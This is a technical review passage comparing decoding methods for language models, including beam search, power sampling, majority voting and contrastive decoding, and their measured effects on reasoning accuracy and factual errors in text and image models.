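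| Writing model and scorer | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, conditional reward model | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, utility model | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, process reward model | 66.4% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, conditional reward model | 67.6% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
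| Qwen2.5-3B, utility model | 71.8% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Zhou and colleagues developed the utility model, which predicts how much a partial solution helps small "student" models. If the students solve a problem 30% of the time from scratch and 55% of the time after reading the partial solution, the partial solution's gain is 25 percentage points. The conditional reward model connects partial solutions to the final outcome. It was trained on step labels from the same source as the process reward model's, so those labels alone can't explain the collapse.

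A fall from 44% to 23% is too large to come from random error in the scores. A process reward model scores whether each step is correct, and a solution can keep adding correct steps without making progress. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, the solutions it chose were longer and often restated finished work. One solution to a tangent-line problem ran to 1,122 tokens and stopped before giving a final answer. A larger pool gives the search more chances to find such text, much as a wider beam in translation is more likely to find an empty sentence.

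### Wider beams on competition maths

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested larger and newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Their beam search keeps the most probable partial texts and uses no reward model. The paper doesn't specify whether the search extends these texts one token at a time or in longer stretches. It lists a temperature of 0.6 for most models, which suggests that the search samples its candidates.

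The experiments used AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. As the beam widened, accuracy dropped sharply above width 2 for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

They also compared a beam of width 8 with a majority vote over eight sampled solutions. Seven models were tested with both methods on three AIME problem sets. Voting scored higher in 19 of the 21 comparisons and tied in one. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0% with beam search and 83.3% with voting. GPT-OSS-120B scored 73.3% with beam search and 80.0% with voting, even though beam search used slightly more tokens. The individual gaps are rough estimates, since each 2025 set has only 15 problems, but the pattern is consistent. On GPQA, the two methods usually scored within a few points of each other.

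This agrees with Dalal and colleagues' result for scores based on a model's own probabilities and extends it to much larger models. A reasoning model's best solution may include an improbable step, such as noticing an error and starting again, and a search for probable text tends to discard the solution at that step.

### A guarantee for beam search

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a much more favourable result. Its search works token by token, but it assumes the user can only sample from the model, not see its probabilities. At each step it samples N next tokens for every partial text, estimates each token's probability from how often it appears, and keeps the b partial texts with the highest estimated probability. A reward model then chooses among the finished texts.

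Beam search has an advantage over independent sampling because it corrects course at every step. Suppose the right answer has 40 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. A complete sample is right with probability 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. Beam search only has to find one likely token at a time. He et al. show that the total amount of sampling it needs can grow polynomially, roughly with the cube of the length.

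Plain beam search can still waste samples on rare tokens. If a token with a true probability of 0.1% appears once in 12 draws, its estimated probability is 8.3%, and many such accidents can push the right text out of the beam. He and colleagues therefore discard tokens that appear too seldom. Their practical version sets the cut-off at 0.3 times the frequency of the most common token, which resembles the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding. In their theoretical analysis, this filter reduces the samples needed per step from the square of 1/p to roughly 1/p, where p is the lowest probability of any right token.

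The proof requires that, at every length t, the right answer's first t tokens have an average log-probability per token at least κ higher than that of any other partial text of t tokens. This is a strong condition. If another text matches the right answer until token t and differs only there, the earlier tokens cancel out, so the right token must be at least exp(tκ) times as probable as the alternative. If κ is 0.01, that factor is 1.1 at the tenth token and about 22,000 at the thousandth.

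The right token is therefore the model's top choice at every step, so greedy decoding with access to the logits would find the right answer in one run, with no beam or reward model. This makes the theorem most relevant to users who can only draw samples. He and colleagues construct a case where the condition does not hold and a beam of width 1 loses the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

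The guarantee also includes an error term for mistakes by the final reward model. This term still grows exponentially with length, and more samples or a wider beam don't reduce it. A version that returns the most probable finished text avoids the term, but it relies even more heavily on that text being right.

In simulations, the filtered search had its largest lead when a complete sample was right only 1% of the time, and almost no lead when it was right 30% of the time. The simulator defined the right answer as the most probable one, so these results can't show whether more probable answers are more likely to be right.

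The test on a real model is more informative. Qwen3-1.7B-Base multiplied 500 pairs of 4 × 4 matrices, with tokens sampled at temperature 1.3. A 7-billion-parameter reward model selected the final answer for both beam methods and the best of the independent samples.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several independent samples | 33.2% | 16,800 |
| Majority vote | 30.4% | 16,800 |
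| Beam search, width 2 | 37.2% | 18,600 |
| Filtered beam search, width 2 | 38.8% | 16,200 |

Wider beams helped considerably. Without the filter, accuracy rose to 48.2% at width 4 and 53.6% at width 8. The best filter settings added 3.0 points at width 4 and 1.4 at width 8, but the standard cut-off of 0.3 did worse than no filter at both widths. The wider searches used more compute, and the independent samples got no matching increase.

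A temperature of 1.3 puts independent sampling at a disadvantage, because one unlikely digit makes the product wrong, while beam search removes most such digits. There is no greedy result for comparison. Searching by probability also suits matrix multiplication, since each digit of the product has only one right value. The result shows that likelihood can guide a search well on some tasks, but it doesn't contradict the losses on competition problems, where a good solution can take many forms.

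### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A different approach raises the probability of every complete text to a power and samples from the result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this the power distribution:

P_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(z | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible texts z. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows the distribution concentrates on the most likely text.

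Low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so separately at each token, which gives different results. Suppose the model starts with A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. It starts with B 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each of those three texts has a probability of 20%.

With α = 2, the weights of the four complete texts are 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 0.28, gives the text starting with A a 57% chance. The matching temperature, 0.5, squares the first-token probabilities instead, giving 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for the alternative, so A has only a 31% chance. The gap widens with further sharpening, to 84% at α = 4 compared with 16% at temperature 0.25. Greedy decoding never picks the text starting with A, an exact search for the mode always does, and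 power sampling sometimes returns the other texts.

Nobody can compute the sum over all texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. If the new version compares better, the program always accepts it. Otherwise, the program accepts it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. After ten attempts, the program moves on to the next block. On MATH500, this method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing one solution.

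| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling, α = 4 | After GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
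| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The GRPO models trained only on maths, so HumanEval tests how well each method carries over to another subject. Lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of power sampling's large gains over temperature 1. On MATH500, power sampling scored 3 to 8 points higher than low-temperature sampling.

Later samplers are much faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how promising each token's continuations are and adjusts the token's probability accordingly, which cuts the delay more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many weighted partial texts in parallel. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 tests and ran 7 to 40 times as fast.

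### Is it sampling or search?

These samplers may work for a simpler reason than the theory suggests. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the samplers don't get close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 partial texts, about eight of them held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct openings.

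They compared it with a plain search that writes 16 texts at temperature 0.25. Every 64 tokens, the search keeps the four texts with the highest total log-probability under the model and copies them. This is a beam search over sampled chunks. They also trained a model to match the power distribution directly. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
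|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Chunk search | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Model trained to match the power distribution | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The chunk search gave nearly the same results as Power-SMC, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping probable text. It also shows that a model's own probability can guide a search over stretches of reasoning, despite Dalal and colleagues' results. Unlike Dalal and colleagues, Talwar and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature and compared texts of roughly equal length, and their test was all maths. On GPQA, the chunk search scored 1.7 to 2.9 points below plain low-temperature sampling on all three models.

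The attempt to match the power distribution more closely failed on the base model because its answers became far too short. Shorter texts have a higher total probability, as in translation, and the faster samplers avoid this problem only because they never reach the power distribution. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose training makes it better at ending answers at the right point, the trained version scored highest of any method.

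Among the texts a model would normally write, likelier solutions are therefore more often right, but this no longer holds near the maximum likelihood. Karan and Du likewise got their best results at α = 4, not at higher values.

### More right solutions, worse votes

Sharpening can also undermine self-consistency, which depends on many different solutions reaching the same answer. Suppose three right solutions have a probability of 10% each, one wrong solution has 14%, and 56 other wrong solutions have 1% each, all with different answers. Without sharpening, the right answer has a total probability of 30% and would easily win a vote over many samples.

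With α = 4, the three right solutions have a combined weight of 3 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00030, the leading wrong one has 0.14⁴ = 0.00038, and the other 56 have almost none. A single sample is now right 44% of the time instead of 30%, but the leading wrong answer comes up 56% of the time, so it wins the vote.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports this effect in practice. In tests of three models on three benchmarks, with votes taken over eight solutions, power sampling at α = 4 lowered the score in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. The same α also affects some problems far more than others, because it multiplies the relative weight of two solutions by exp(3g), where g is the gap between their log-probabilities. A gap of 1 gives a factor of 20, and a gap of 5 gives a factor of more than three million.

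Yang and colleagues weight each solution by its probability rank among solutions to the same problem instead of by its raw probability, and they limit the extra weight that the top ranks can receive. Voting over ordinary samples with these weights reversed the losses and did better than standard voting. The probabilities still helped to identify the right answer once no single solution could dominate the vote.

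## Do these methods make models more factual?

A model can give a false name or date because it failed to produce a fact it had learned or because it never learned the fact. People recommend deterministic decoding for accuracy because they think sampling introduces errors, and contrastive methods because they think contrast brings out facts the model already holds. Some also hope that either approach will help when the model never learned the fact, which is much harder to justify.

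### Does randomness cause false statements?

Sampling sometimes picks an improbable token, and an improbable name or date is more likely to be wrong. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) found that their base models made fewer factual errors with greedy decoding than with top-p sampling, but the greedy text was more repetitive. They proposed lowering p over the course of each sentence because they thought a random choice harms accuracy more near the end, where a name or date often completes the claim.

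Newer tests find a much smaller effect, perhaps because sampling picks improbable tokens less often after instruction tuning. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was the older Falcon-7B, which fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, reports that temperature has a negligible effect on false statements.

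*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test. Roig built documents from a database of made-up facts, so every right answer was known in advance, and included questions about things the documents never mentioned. Thirty-five open-weight models answered at four temperatures, with eight runs at each. The table shows how often each temperature performed best across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

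| Measure | Temperature 0 best | 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Finding a fact in one document | 47% | 53% |
| Combining facts from several documents | 57% | 43% |
| Not inventing an answer | 47% | 53% |

Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase invented answers for most models. But this conclusion rests on comparing zero with the best of three other settings. If temperature made no difference, zero would come out best only about a quarter of the time. It came out best 47% of the time, which is mild evidence in its favour.

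The gaps were also small, with the best and worst temperatures typically differing by about two points in overall accuracy on the shortest documents. The choice of model mattered far more, since each model's lowest rate of invented answers ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. On longer documents, some models generated text without stopping up to 48 times as often at temperature zero as at temperature 1.

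Many false answers don't come from random sampling. *The Alignment Paradox* used greedy decoding on 22,267 trivia questions and counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong and its tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Mistral-7B made 97 confident errors as a base model and 1,366 after instruction tuning. When such questions were resampled at temperature 0.7, Mistral repeated the same false answer 68% of the time and gave the right one 7% of the time. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 72% and 6%. A majority vote over samples would therefore usually return the same mistake.

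### The case for contrast

The best argument for contrastive methods is that models often encode more knowledge than their output shows. For example, when given the right first token, Sok and colleagues' models could correctly complete many answers they had previously got wrong. If a popular misconception is already probable in a weak prediction and the correct answer is not, subtracting the weak prediction should favour the correct answer.

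*PruneCD* supports this argument but criticizes how DoLa gets its weak prediction. On 1,000 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early predictions DoLa selected had an average entropy of 11.75. The maximum is log 128,256, or 11.76, which occurs when all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Subtracting a uniform prediction changes every token's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so DoLa's subtraction had almost no useful effect on these questions.

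*PruneCD* instead skips a few layers and runs the rest of the model to the end. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the resulting prediction has an entropy of 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the full model, and shares an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model's top 25. The early predictions shared only 0.43. To choose which layers to skip, the team removed one layer at a time and picked those whose removal most reduced MC1 on a validation split of TruthfulQA.

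| Test | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers that are true | 88.9% | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers that are informative | 42.0% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |

The usual summary score multiplies the first two rows, which gives 37% for greedy decoding, 53% for DoLa and 79% for PruneCD. DoLa scores much higher than greedy decoding even though its false answers rose from 11% to 21%. A refusal counts as true, so nearly all the false answers must be among the informative ones. On that assumption, 73% of the informative answers were true with greedy decoding, 69% with DoLa and 92% with PruneCD. DoLa made the model answer more often but slightly less reliably, while PruneCD improved both.

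PruneCD's result is the strongest recent evidence that contrastive decoding makes written answers more factual, but the improvement doesn't extend to ordinary facts. The gains were about half a point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The method also chose its layers using TruthfulQA, which probably helped it most on that test. *LayerCake* reports a ten-point gain on TriviaQA for Llama 2 7B, so larger gains in recall are possible on an older base model.

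### Layer contrast on confident errors

The September 2026 study *The Alignment Paradox* ran a harder test, trying 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. A setting qualified only if the model kept at least 97% of its right answers. The best qualifying settings had a net gain of two to four right answers. The table shows results for five of the settings, converted from percentages to numbers of answers.

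| Model and layer subtracted | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, layer 31 of 32 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 20 of 32 | 22 | 16 | +6 (disqualified) |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 35 of 36 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 34 of 36 | 8 | 89 | −81 (disqualified) |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 24 of 36 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

The 97% rule disqualifies a Mistral setting that corrected more answers than it spoiled in the test. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas in the full set of questions Mistral gave about three confident right answers for every confident error. At the same rates, the setting would correct about 150 errors in the full set and spoil about 330 right answers.

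In another test, on Llama 3 8B, layer contrast removed 8.3% of confident errors and kept 97.1% of the right answers, the best result of five methods. However, an error also counted as removed if the model declined to answer.

These tests used a simplified form of DoLa. The paper describes subtracting a fixed fraction of one layer's logits, and doesn't mention DoLa's automatic choice of layer or its plausibility constraint. The constraint would have prevented the worst losses but also blocked most of the corrections, because it leaves only the top token once that token's probability passes about 91%. In a three-token answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of at least 0.95, at most one token can be below 91%. DoLa as published could therefore change few confident answers, whether right or wrong. It could change more of the less confident errors, of which Mistral made 11,605,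 but the paper did not test the 24 settings on those.

### Do the layers contain the missing fact?

*The Alignment Paradox* reads a prediction from every layer, much as DoLa does, to explain the poor results. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two logits stayed close to zero for roughly the first 26 layers and then grew past 4 within three layers. The pattern was the same whether confident answers were right or wrong.

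This supports part of DoLa's assumption, since predictions of names do settle in the later layers. But if the right and wrong names are both improbable until the last few layers, subtracting an early layer's prediction raises the wrong name's score too.

When the models were confidently wrong, they ranked the right answer much higher for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Its first token had a median rank of 6 in Mistral and 5 in Qwen on TriviaQA, whose facts are better known, but 42 and 16 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. DoLa's assumption may therefore be reasonable for a well-known fact that competes with a popular mistake, which is what TruthfulQA tests, and wrong for an obscure one.

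The layers do contain some information about errors. The team trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to tell from a layer's vectors whether a confident answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, a probe on the middle or late layers ranked them correctly about 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes didn't test whether the layers retain the right name, though the paper's main text cites them as evidence that the layers don't. The error information could help a model decline to answer, but DoLa can't use it directly because it only compares scores for tokens.

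### The dispute over image models

Researchers have tested how contrastive decoding works more thoroughly in models that read images. Many of these tests use POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The correct answer to half of the questions is "yes". In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. Visual contrastive decoding subtracts the model's prediction for a distorted copy of the picture.

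On one set of pictures, the model's share of "yes" answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4% and its accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another, the share rose from 54.0% to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The extra "yes" answers helped only where the model had been answering "yes" too rarely. The method produced them because the distorted picture made the model favour "no", so subtracting that prediction favoured "yes". Adding a request to answer "yes" where possible gave similar gains.

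The plausibility constraint creates a second false gain when the baseline is sampling. In one example, a model was asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone. It gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling would be wrong 8.8% of the time. The usual cut-off is a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers "no". Greedy decoding would give the same answer, so the subtraction contributes nothing here.

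The July 2026 follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended this criticism to written captions. It tested sampling with the constraint but without the subtraction. The table shows the share of captions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better. SID makes its weak prediction from the least informative parts of the image.

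| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on both models, as it had on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Replacing the subtraction with random noise of a similar size lowered LLaVA's rate from 57.2% to 51.4% for visual contrastive decoding and left it about the same for SID. On POPE, adding one constant, which contains no information about any picture, to every "yes" score raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of three contrastive methods did. That gain is slightly inflated because the team picked the best constant on the same questions. The study covers only three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the captions test recognises only 80 kinds of object.

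### CONCOR's partial answer to the critics

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree that the usual scores are misleading but find a useful signal in some contrasts. Their November 2026 benchmark shows a model 2,000 pictures and asks it to choose an object from five options. They read the logits before the constraint removes any candidates, and measure

Δ(present object) − Δ(absent object)

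where Δ is an object's logit for the normal input minus its logit for the altered one. A positive result means that the contrast favours the object that is really there. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer. ICD contrasts the normal prompt with one containing a misleading instruction, and AvisC alters the model's internal representation of the image.

| Method | Contrast favours the right object | Accuracy | Accuracy with triple the contrast |
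|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

AvisC corrected 255 wrong answers and made only 15 correct ones wrong, while SID corrected 288 and made 81 wrong. This explains why strengthening the contrast helped AvisC and hurt SID. Results also depended on the model. ICD lowered the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP's accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

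SID's success here is compatible with its poor results in the follow-up. In the follow-up's POPE tests, SID moved answers towards "yes" by an average of 3.11 when the object was present and 1.61 when the model had wrongly seen an absent one. Both shifts favour "yes", so SID doesn't correct the false answers. But when the model has to choose between two objects, a larger boost for the one that is present can put it ahead.

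*CONCOR* therefore refutes the strongest version of the criticism, that contrast never carries useful information. It doesn't show that the methods improve captions, where the model has to name objects without a list. In Chen and colleagues' own caption tests, the constraint also lowered the rate of invented objects for all four methods tested.

### How much of this applies to DoLa?

The criticism of the plausibility constraint applies to tests that compare DoLa with sampling, but not to DoLa's original text-generation results. Chuang and colleagues compared greedy DoLa with ordinary greedy decoding, and the constraint alone can't change greedy output. The constraint can, however, affect DoLa's multiple-choice scores because it heavily penalizes discarded tokens.

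A closer parallel to the shift towards "yes" appears on TruthfulQA, where DoLa moves some models from "I have no comment" towards giving an answer. This raises the combined score if the models had been declining too often. The repetition penalty could be partly responsible, because the standard TruthfulQA prompt includes "I have no comment" as an example answer, and common implementations penalise tokens from the prompt as well as tokens the model has written. A fair test would apply the same penalty to greedy decoding.

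*Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) used greedy decoding for every method it compared, and DoLa lowered POPE accuracy on all four image models tested.

| Model | POPE accuracy, greedy / DoLa | Captions with an invented object, greedy / DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.2% / 77.8% | 57.6% / 74.4% |
| Shikra | 77.2% / 63.3% | 61.0% / 50.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 87.7% / 81.8% | 50.8% / 53.6% |
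| InstructBLIP | 76.4% / 56.2% | 52.6% / 73.0% |

Shikra's captions seem to improve, but its repetition rate rose from 0.4 to 286 per thousand, and a repetitive caption has less room to mention new objects. The study used DoLa's recommended settings, which its developers chose for text, so better settings might reduce the losses. The study's results don't support the idea that layer contrast improves accuracy in general.

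### Choosing an answer and writing one

A method can improve multiple-choice scores without changing what the model writes. Suppose a model gives a true answer a probability of 0.010, a listed false answer 0.012 and an unlisted false answer 0.300. A contrastive method might rank the true answer above the listed false one and earn full marks on that question, but the model would still write the unlisted answer.

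Scores for written answers can also rise without a matching gain on multiple-choice questions. In *PruneCD*'s tests of the 8-billion-parameter model, DoLa left MC1 almost unchanged and lowered MC3, but raised the combined score for written answers by 15 points. Neither result shows that the model recalled more facts. Sakai and colleagues say that DoLa tends to concentrate its score on one answer, which suits MC1, while their attention-based rules spread it over several true answers, which suits MC2 and MC3. Part of the difference between methods therefore reflects the scoring rule. Sakai and colleagues left written answers to future work.

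Long answers are a better test of everyday use, but there is little evidence on them. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* used LongFact, which checks each claim in a long response. With DoLa, the share of correct claims fell significantly on some models. SLED tended to stop early, which limits mistakes but leaves out information. The paper introduces a competing method, but its result for DoLa agrees with the low FActScore that Shi and colleagues measured.

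The newer tests of text models in *PruneCD* and *The Alignment Paradox* applied layer contrast to models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether it would help a current frontier model. Outsiders can't run it on closed models, and *HalluHard* notes that users can't change the temperature of the GPT models it tested.

### When the model lacks the fact

A decoding method can only rearrange the scores the model provides. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the first token of the right answer ranked below the top hundred in 35% of Mistral's confident errors on PopQA and 19% of Qwen's. The plausibility constraint would discard nearly all such tokens. Without it, a method would have to promote the right token over a hundred or more others, with little to distinguish it. The tokens ranked second to fifth are often not names, and in Mistral, 27% of them were punctuation or fragments of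 one or two characters.

The best response is then to decline, but asking a model to do this can also lose correct answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, an instruction to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% of confident errors but kept only 65% of the right answers.

Supplying documents gives the model facts it lacks, though it may still invent others. When Roig asked about things that weren't in the documents, GLM 4.6 invented answers 7% of the time with 32,000 tokens of documents and 70% of the time with 200,000, even at the best temperature for each length. None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%.
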